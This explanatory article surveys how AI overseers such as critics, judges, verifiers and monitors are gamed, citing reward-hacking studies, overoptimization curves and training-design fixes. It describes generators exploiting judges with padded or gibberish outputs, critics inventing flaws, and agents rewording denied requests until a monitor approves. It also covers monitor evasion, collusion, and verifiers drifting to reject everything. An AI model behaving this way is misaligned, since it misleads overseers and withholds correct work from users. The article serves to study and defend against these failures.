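# When AI Overseers Are Optimized: How Critics, Judges and Monitors Get Gamed

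## Overseers, their rewards, and where optimization pressure acts

An AI overseer is a model that evaluates the work of another model, the generator. Developers use overseers during training, when the overseer's scores steer what the generator learns, and after release, when the overseer reads the generator's output and flags or blocks whatever looks wrong. Both uses are now routine. At OpenAI, for example, a reviewing model checks every proposed code change, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). People oversee models too, but models produce more code than anyone can read closely. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues expected that even experienced experts would soon be unable to judge model output reliably (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

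An overseer that does well on a test set can do badly once a generator has trained against its scores. It can also go wrong without this pressure if its own training rewards something slightly different from good reviewing.

### Reinforcement learning and the missing answer key

Most of these problems arise in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, something gives each answer a score (the reward), and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained code checkers with an algorithm called GRPO. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, reinforcing those that score above the group's average and suppressing those below it. If four programs score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, so the last two become more likely and the first two less likely,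 regardless of why they got those scores.

For some tasks, a program can supply the score by comparing a mathematical answer with an answer key or by running tests on code. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a separate type of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Much of what people ask of a model has no answer key. The older method for these requests is to have people compare answers, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and train the language model against that reward model. A newer method is to have a language model grade answers using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, mention creative writing and healthcare among the areas where developers now do this.

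Code falls in between. Tests can show that a program is wrong but rarely that it is right, and they cover only part of what the user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a three-way trade-off between cost, capturing the user's intent, and resistance to gaming. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but shallow. Expert reviewers understand the user's intent and resist gaming, but developers can't hire enough of them. AI judges are cheap and capture more of the intent than tests do, but a generator that keeps improving can learn to exploit them.

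### One program, four kinds of overseer

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that opens a file but rejects any path outside the directory `/safedir`, an example from McAleese and colleagues. The generator writes code that checks whether the path begins with the characters `/safedir`. This check is insecure because it also accepts `/safedir_old/passwords`, which begins with the same characters. A second model then receives the request and the code.

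If the second model writes out the flaws it finds, it is a critic. A good critique here would quote the line with the prefix check and explain which paths it wrongly allows. If the model returns a score or a verdict, such as 3 out of 10, it is a judge, and developers often use that score as the generator's reward. A reward model trained on human comparisons is also a judge. A verifier determines only whether the answer or proof is correct, and here it should return "incorrect". *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classifies verifiers by whether they check only the final answer or each step of the reasoning.

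A monitor looks for misbehavior. It may read the generator's outputs, its reasoning text, or its internal activations (the numbers the network computes along the way). A monitor need not flag an honest mistake in the prefix check, but it should raise an alarm if the generator deleted the test that would have exposed the mistake. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Auto-review, a monitor that can block actions. When a coding agent requests an action outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it normally works in, a separate agent approves or denies the request. The developers split the roles because training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat the approval step as an obstacle.

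These roles overlap. One model can write a critique and end it with a verdict, and the 2025 post on code review calls OpenAI's reviewer an output monitor even though it writes comments like a critic. The generator and reviewer in that system are also the same underlying model given different tasks. An overseer's label is less useful for predicting how it will fail than knowing whether a generator trains or searches against its output and what reward, if any, the overseer receives for that output.

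### The proxy score and the true goal

The developer wants a function that opens only permitted files. The reviewer produces a number. That number is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the true goal, and the two come apart whenever the reviewer is wrong. Wang and colleagues write the score of an AI judge as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

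Bias is whatever the judge systematically overrates or underrates, such as self-praise in an answer. Noise is error with no pattern. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. This excludes a run in which quality rises slightly while the bias term rises sharply, which a developer would probably also want to know about. Applying the definition requires both the judge's scores and ground truth, meaning the correct label, known independently of the overseer under test.

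Goodhart's law is the general statement of the problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, choosing high scores also favors outputs that scored well by chance. In the extremal kind, optimization reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In the causal kind, the optimizer changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as the length of a program's comments. In the adversarial kind, another optimizer exploits the proxy for its own ends.

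Only the regressional kind has a tidy formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy equal to true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among answers whose proxy score is some amount above average, true quality is on average above its own average by only the fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

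of that amount. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. This is disappointing but fairly harmless, because a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. When true quality starts to fall as the proxy rises, as it did in their experiments, simple noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

### Training and selection

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a system toward whatever raises a given score. Training changes the weights, while selection just keeps the best-scoring candidate, which could be an answer, a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training), a prompt, or the overseer itself.

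Selecting the highest-scoring output can exploit a judge's mistakes even though no model learns anything. If a task is so hard that the generator never solves it, and a judge mistakenly gives full marks to one flawed program in a hundred, the judge is right 99% of the time on single programs. But if the generator writes 200 programs independently and the one with the highest score is kept, the chance that at least one gets full marks is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. In that case, the procedure returns a flawed program with full marks. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this effect the overfitting tax, meaning that the evaluator is more likely to overrate the winner when a search ranks more candidates.

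The 99% is the judge's static accuracy, measured on a fixed set of cases before anything optimizes against it. Its robustness under optimization is how much of that accuracy remains after training or selection. The two can differ greatly, as they do here, and published accuracy figures are often static.

Selection can also happen without anyone planning it. A coding agent that rewords a denied request until the monitor approves some version is running a best-of-many search against the monitor. Auto-review stops the session after repeated denials, partly to make such gaming less likely. Similarly, when developers try fifty reviewer prompts on one labeled test set and keep the one that scores best, part of its lead will be luck.

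### Where the pressure lands

In the simplest arrangement, the overseer stays fixed while the generator is trained. Suppose the generator happens to add a comment above the faulty prefix check stating that the code blocks all outside paths, and the judge scores programs with such comments slightly higher. The update then makes the comment more common in the next batch, while the check remains faulty. The same process occurs when the overseer is a monitor whose alarms reduce the reward. The generator can increase its reward either by stopping the misbehavior or by continuing it in a form the monitor misses, and the penalty alone does not distinguish the two.

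Optimization pressure can instead act on the overseer, if the overseer is trained on its own reward. To train the critic that McAleese and colleagues describe, OpenAI sampled several critiques of each answer and had contractors rate them. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The reward model therefore judged the critic as an overseer judges a generator. The critic could score higher by finding real bugs, or possibly by writing whatever resembles a thorough review, and this failure can occur even if the generator doesn't change.

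Co-training puts optimization pressure on the overseer and the generator in the same training process. In *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, the critic proposes a likely flaw, an external validator checks it, and both the critic and the generator update. The Qwen Team argue that something like this is unavoidable, because no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves. The case for updating the overseer is sound but incomplete. A generator can't settle into exploiting a weakness that keeps disappearing, but two models that update together need an external check, such as *RLAC*'s validator, to keep their scores accurate. Without one, they might learn to agree with each other because that earns the most reward.

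### Four failures

Four failures follow from these arrangements, and they call for different evidence.

| Failure | Whose reward rises | Misled party | What an outside observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited judge | The generator's | The judge, and anyone who trusts its scores | Scores climb while quality, measured against ground truth, stalls or falls |
| Self-gaming critic | The overseer's | The developers who train it and the users who read its reviews | The overseer's reward climbs, but it separates good work from bad no better than before |
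| Evaded monitor | The generator's | Whoever takes silence from the monitor as good news | Alarms become rarer, while independent audits still find the misbehavior |
| Collusion | Both | Whoever relies on the check | The two models agree more and both score well, while bad work passes an outside check less often than theirs |

The table uses "self-gaming critic" for any overseer that hacks its own reward, including judges, verifiers and monitors. An exploited judge lets bad work through by overrating an answer, while an evaded monitor does so by missing behavior it used to detect. Collusion requires both sides to gain, but neither has to plan or intend it. Two models that share training data may overlook the same bug without either being rewarded for it. These correlated errors can look like collusion to someone who sees only the verdicts.

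### A reviewer that rejects everything

A reviewer that marks every program as buggy has a recall, the share of bad items that an overseer catches, of 100%. Bottman and Oblomkov point this out, so they also report how often their code checkers accept correct programs. OpenAI's tests of Auto-review likewise pair the share of dangerous actions it denies with its approval rate on ordinary requests. Together, the two figures show that a reviewer that rejects everything is useless, but they don't show whether its behavior is error, caution or reward hacking.

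In their 2025 post, Trębacz and colleagues value a review comment by what it saves if it is right, minus the effort of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. If catching a bug saves 100 units, checking takes 1 and a false alarm does 4 units of harm, a comment is worth making when the chance of a real bug exceeds about 5%. If catching the bug saves only 10 units, the threshold rises to about 36%. A reviewer can therefore have good reason to reject a lot of sound code, and Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training but require precision from the deployed reviewer. Even a reviewer this cautious still passes programs that are almost certainly fine. Rejecting every program would be useless in training, because if all programs get the same failing score, every score equals the group's average and a GRPO update has nothing to reinforce.

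That leaves error and reward hacking, which can be told apart by the reviewer's training history. If the reviewer never learned to tell good code from bad and rejects by default, it is in error. But if 80% of the programs in its training set were faulty and each correct verdict earned one point, rejecting everything would earn an average of 0.8 points per program without any reading of the code. If the reviewer drifted toward that habit as its reward rose, this is overseer reward hacking. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) saw a verifier drift toward rejecting everything when wrong solutions dominated its training data, and they balanced the data to prevent it. A reward can also cause excess rejections that are closer to error than to reward hacking. When Bottman and Oblomkov gave very large rewards for confirmed bugs, their checkers began to reject correct programs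 too, although those rejections could earn nothing, because the habit had spread from the buggy programs.

The table quickly rules out the other three failures, because each requires the generator's reward to rise, and a generator facing this reviewer gets no reward. A reviewer that approves everything is harder to diagnose. A useful test is to show it faulty programs written before the generator began training. If it still rejects those, the generator has probably found something that this reviewer overrates or misses. If it approves them too, the fault is in the reviewer, and the next step is to examine what its own training rewarded.

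## A fixed judge exploited by the model it scores

A judge's static accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the generator produces. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so it accepts 42 answers, of which 36 (86%) are correct. Now suppose training moves half of the wrong answers into a form that the judge always accepts. The judge then accepts the same 36 correct answers, the 30 wrong answers in the new form, and 3 of the other 30 wrong answers. Acceptance rises to 69%, but only 52% of accepted answers are correct. The judge's accuracy on this generator has dropped from 90% to 63%, even though the judge hasn't changed and the generator is no better at the task.

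Further training can make this worse. The judge accepts the new form every time but accepts ordinary correct answers only 90% of the time, so the exploit earns a higher average reward. A generator that maximized its reward would put every answer in that form, and the reward would then give it no incentive to solve even the questions it can.

### Overoptimization curves

Developers had often seen this effect but had rarely measured it, because human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human labelers. Its scores counted as ground truth (the "gold" score), and its choices between pairs of answers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a generator against each proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, along one curve for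 best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$R$ is the average gold score, with the starting generator's average set to zero. The distance $d$ is $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting generator and $\pi$ the optimized one. The KL divergence under the root is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{init}}$. It is zero for an unchanged generator. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to data separately for each method. $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization lowers the gold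 score.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value of zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$ and $d$ is its square root, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives $d\approx 2.4$. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

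Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they held up better under optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalizing the generator for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, so overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model.

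Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating their curves, because their generators were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. The gold score also came from a model, so it doesn't reflect any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) found hardly any of the early benefit from optimization that the curves assume. He trained two small Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each judge was a frozen language model that saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. Wang asked it whether the final answer was correct and used its calibrated probability of "Yes" as the reward. He used eight judges in 12 judge-generator pairs, with two to four runs per pair.

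The table gives each judge's AUC before training, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is random guessing). The last two columns use what Wang calls the fooled fraction, which is how far the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers has moved from its starting value toward 100%. For example, the 7B Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller generator's wrong answers to accepting 47%, which is 37% of the way to 100%.

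| Judge | Generator | AUC at start | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Held-out accuracy, start to step 150 | Steps until 30% fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 17 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 23 | 65% |
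| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 45 | 41% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 34 | 80% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 23 | 67% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 | 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 | 85% |
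| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | not logged | 61% → 47% | 18 | 98% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang logged it. No pair's accuracy on the 200 held-out problems, averaged over runs, rose by more than 3.7 points (about one standard error) at any point in training.

Wang tested whether the recipe was too short to teach these generators anything by rerunning it with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B generator then gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges do explain its missing improvement. The 0.5B generator gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of improvement may have nothing to do with the judges. The judges do seem to explain its collapses, because it still scored 32% at step 150 with the answer key as its reward, against 2% under the weakest OLMo judge.

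A developer watching the training logs could easily have missed this. The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs. In the four of those pairs that Wang examined, most of the rise was sharpening, meaning that the generator's random samples concentrated on the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability. The accuracy of those most likely answers did not detectably change.

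The accepted errors also look ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge scored the solution 0.82. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang read, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem and 54 in the arithmetic. Accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than rejected ones, so length doesn't explain why the judge accepted them.

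### Judge quality or the gap to the generator

Wang designed the 12 pairs to test a claim about what determines how quickly a generator learns to exploit a fixed judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the generator). If so, every fixed judge will eventually become inadequate, because generators keep improving. On the rival account, the speed depends on the judge's own quality, so a developer could measure that once and pay for a better judge.

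As the baseline for their debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class generator on competition-style mathematics against a frozen, weaker Flash Lite judge. Reward rose while accuracy fell, and this happened faster with an even weaker judge. But a weaker judge is both lower in quality and further behind the generator, so either could explain the result.

To separate them, Wang compared judge-generator pairs in which the worse judge had the larger lead over its generator. The 3B Qwen judge is further ahead of the 0.5B generator than the 7B judge is of the 1.5B generator, in both parameters and skill. The gap account therefore predicts that the 3B judge should take at least as long to be fooled. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 30% after 17 steps and 50% after 26, while the 7B judge's took 45 and 90 steps. In a second comparison, the worse judge was again fooled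 sooner.

Across all 12 pairs, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). It's unclear whether AUC is the better predictor, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the generator's accuracy, so for any one generator, ranking judges by gap and by AUC gives the same order. Only comparisons between generators can separate the two predictors, and there were only two generators. AUC also depends partly on the generator, since the 1.5B Qwen judge scored 0.74 on one generator's answers and 0.68 on the other's. The pairs share judges and generators, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

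The larger problem is that Kenton and colleagues' claim is about judges weaker than the generator, and Wang includes only one judge smaller than its generator. That judge solves the problems about as well as the generator (58.5% against 61%) and comes from a different model family. It showed no sign of a gap effect, but the judge it was compared with already had a fooled fraction of 97%, so the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse. Judge quality looks like the better predictor when the judge is at least as capable as the generator, but the question is open when the judge is less capable.

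A judge's size is a poor substitute for measuring its quality. Larger judges did better within each family, but among the 7B and 8B judges, the final fooled fraction ranged from 37% for Qwen to 85% for OLMo-2.

### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

A rubric breaks a judge's decision into small yes-or-no questions, which should leave less room for error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen generator on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of rubric items newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

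Under the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of errors, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14B and 32B generators and found almost the same rise. The gap account predicts a steeper rise when the gap is wider, so this result counts somewhat against it, although each configuration was run only once.

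A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% covered errors or unwanted content. The generator had learned to satisfy the rubric, so a judge that applied the rubric more accurately would not have caught these problems.

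### Why static accuracy misleads

Training a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers that compare a mathematical answer with the reference answer. They fine-tuned a 1.5B model for this task, which raised its recall on correct answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. When they used it as part of the reward for training a generator, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations and diverged from the score given by GPT-4o, their independent check. The generator had learned to output a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. The reward stayed stable with the same model before fine-tuning and with xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Wang's correlation between AUC and robustness may therefore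 not extend to trained verifiers, since all of his judges were general-purpose models with no such training.

Huang and colleagues were puzzled that the original model also accepted "{" and similar strings at high rates when they tested it directly. To explain this, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a flaw matters only if the generator happens to produce the output that triggers it. They calculate a pattern's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, by multiplying the number of answers per step by how often the generator produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. If a generator writes a lone "{" in 2% of 256 answers, or about five times per step, the exposure is 3.2 with the fine-tuned verifier, which accepts that string on 63% of problems, and 0.7 with the original, which accepts it on 13%. In the main runs,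 no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread through the generator's answers.

Twelve of those 36 runs ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the generator first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in six of the 12, and the generator's habits alone in two. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO scales each reward by the spread within its group, so if the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5.

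The untrained generator produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data. This greatly limits the predictions, because the results show which loophole prevails once a generator already produces several, but are weaker evidence of how a generator would find one unaided.

One way a generator can learn to exploit a judge's bias is by being rewarded for good answers that also contain the feature the judge favors. Wang and colleagues added known biases to a rubric judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, and recorded when the generator began to exploit each one. It took 460 and 478 steps to begin exploiting the two biases most strongly linked to failed answers early in training. It began exploiting the other four, which had a weaker link to failure or a slight link to success, after 68 to 301 steps. This pattern is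 consistent with the explanation, but with only six successful cases it is no more than suggestive.

The direction of a judge's errors matters too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a generator explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Software can compute exactly which features of the request mattered in this task. One of their deliberately degraded verifiers checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The generator learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Random errors in reading the citations slowed learning but didn't produce this padding. The damage was in the same direction in every replication, but its size varied a lot.

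### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of when reward and correctness part ways. They model training as gradient flow, an idealized process with infinitely small, noise-free steps, and assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness is $p(1-q)$, and it falls while reward rises if

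$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors take over the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. The share of errors grows whenever

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

Each $\bar s$ is the gradient of a log-probability, the direction in which to change the weights to make accepted errors ($H$), correct answers ($G$) or rejected answers ($N$) more likely. The first term is positive when an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct ones, much as in the bias experiments. The second term is never negative and, other things equal, grows with $q$, so accepted errors tend to make further accepted errors more likely.

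Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on detection. They compare two cases with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training produces the same answers, verdicts and gradients in both, so telling them apart requires outside information about correctness. In a test where the generator had to replace a string of digits and the verifier checked only the last two, ordinary training reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% correctness. Checking a random quarter of accepted answers against the truth, and using the results to correct the updates, raised correctness to 95.2%. The task was built to be exploitable and the audit labels were perfect, so real audits would probably do less well.

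The proof rules out a guarantee, but warning signs can still work in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues found one by measuring the probability the generator assigns to its own rubric-guided answers when the rubric is not in the prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. However, they needed the panel's scores to show that the signal was reliable.

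### Errors that carry over to new questions

An exploit like "{" works on any question, but many of a judge's errors concern a single answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which kinds of error a generator continues to exploit on questions it never trained on. Their 7B and 8B generators could answer a factual question or say "I don't know". A generator earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining.

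The judge's mistakes about single answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Preferences about form did carry over. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers on new questions in all eight runs.

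Errors about a whole category also spread. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on those verdicts, refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of them. To confirm the cause, the researchers took a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key and changed only its 12 verdicts on these capitals by hand. Refusals rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected. Abstaining earns more reward than giving answers the judge rejects, so this isn't an exploit. Overall accuracy and abstention rates looked normal, so a developer tracking only those would have missed the problem.

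Adding more judges didn't help, because their errors were correlated. Under a majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, the generators still lost 85% to 95% of the category. Yue and Vance did better without a judge, by rewarding each generator for matching the most common answer among its own samples from before training, and for abstaining where those samples disagreed. The generators then kept about 90% of the capitals. On new questions, their average score was within 0.2 points out of 100 of the one they reached when trained with the answer key.

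## Critics and verifiers that game their own reward

Unlike a frozen judge, an overseer in training has a reward of its own, and what it learns depends on what is rewarded. Developers commonly reward it for reaching a known verdict, for writing critiques that people rate highly, or for giving the same reasons as a human reviewer. Some developers only adjust its prompt and keep the version that scores best. Others reward a critic for refuting a generator, or train a verifier on deliberately deceptive solutions, but those methods involve a second model that is also learning.

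### Rewards for the right verdict

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier had to do the same without a reference solution. For each proof, it listed the problems it found and gave a score. If its output followed the required format, its reward was

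$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

This formula doesn't include the list of problems. Suppose a proof has a small gap in its third step, and the mathematicians scored it 0.5. A verifier that finds the gap and scores the proof 0.5 earns the full reward, but so does one that scores it 0.5 and reports a division by zero that isn't there. A verifier that finds the real gap but treats it as fatal scores the proof 0 and earns a reward of only 0.5, so in this case training favors the invented problem over the real one.

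To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to read the verifier's analysis and grade it. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. It learned from analyses that mathematicians had graded 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward of the same form. Its grade then became another factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

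With plausible grades from the meta-verifier, the example now comes out differently:

| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap, answers 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw, answers 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the gap but calls it fatal, answers 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The invented complaint drops from joint first to last if the meta-verifier detects it. But if the meta-verifier gave full marks to more than a quarter of invented complaints, inventing a flaw would again earn more on average than giving the harsh but genuine analysis.

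After this change, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's rating was also part of the verifier's reward, so it could have risen either because the verifier stopped inventing flaws or because it learned which invented flaws the meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians could tell which explanation is right by grading a sample of analyses from before and after the change.

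Indirect evidence supports the more favorable explanation. The finished system used the verifier's analyses to repair and select its own proofs, and mathematicians gave those proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. A verifier that mostly invented flaws would probably have been a poor guide. But this result mainly concerns the proofs the system finally approved, so it is weaker evidence about whether the verifier's complaints about bad proofs were real.

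A correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning because there are few verdicts to choose from. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that compare two answers and pick the better one. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of a 7B reward model's. On mathematics problems, models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The figures for critiques may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human reviewer's, even if it identified a real problem that the reviewer had missed.

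Yang and colleagues saw a similar gap when they generated training critiques with a model that could see the correct solution. They kept only critiques that reached the right verdict, but just 77% to 80% of those critiques were correct in manual checks.

Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a user who wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human reviewers preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but it praised the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. The larger o3 model made the same choice and gave three of the reviewers' four reasons. Across the benchmark, the two models reached the right verdict about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost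 50% fewer of the human reasons. A generator trained against a judge like o3-mini could earn reward by adding such a heading without meeting the limit.

When Yang and colleagues' verifier drifted toward rejecting everything, it was earning reward without needing to read the solutions at all. Suppose a fraction $w$ of solutions are wrong, and the verifier answers "false" with probability $q$ whatever the solution contains. Its expected reward is

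$$wq+(1-w)(1-q),$$

which changes by $2w-1$ for each unit increase in $q$. About 75% of their training solutions were wrong, which gives a slope of 0.5 and pushes the verifier toward answering "false" every time. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions the slope is zero, which explains why balancing the data worked.

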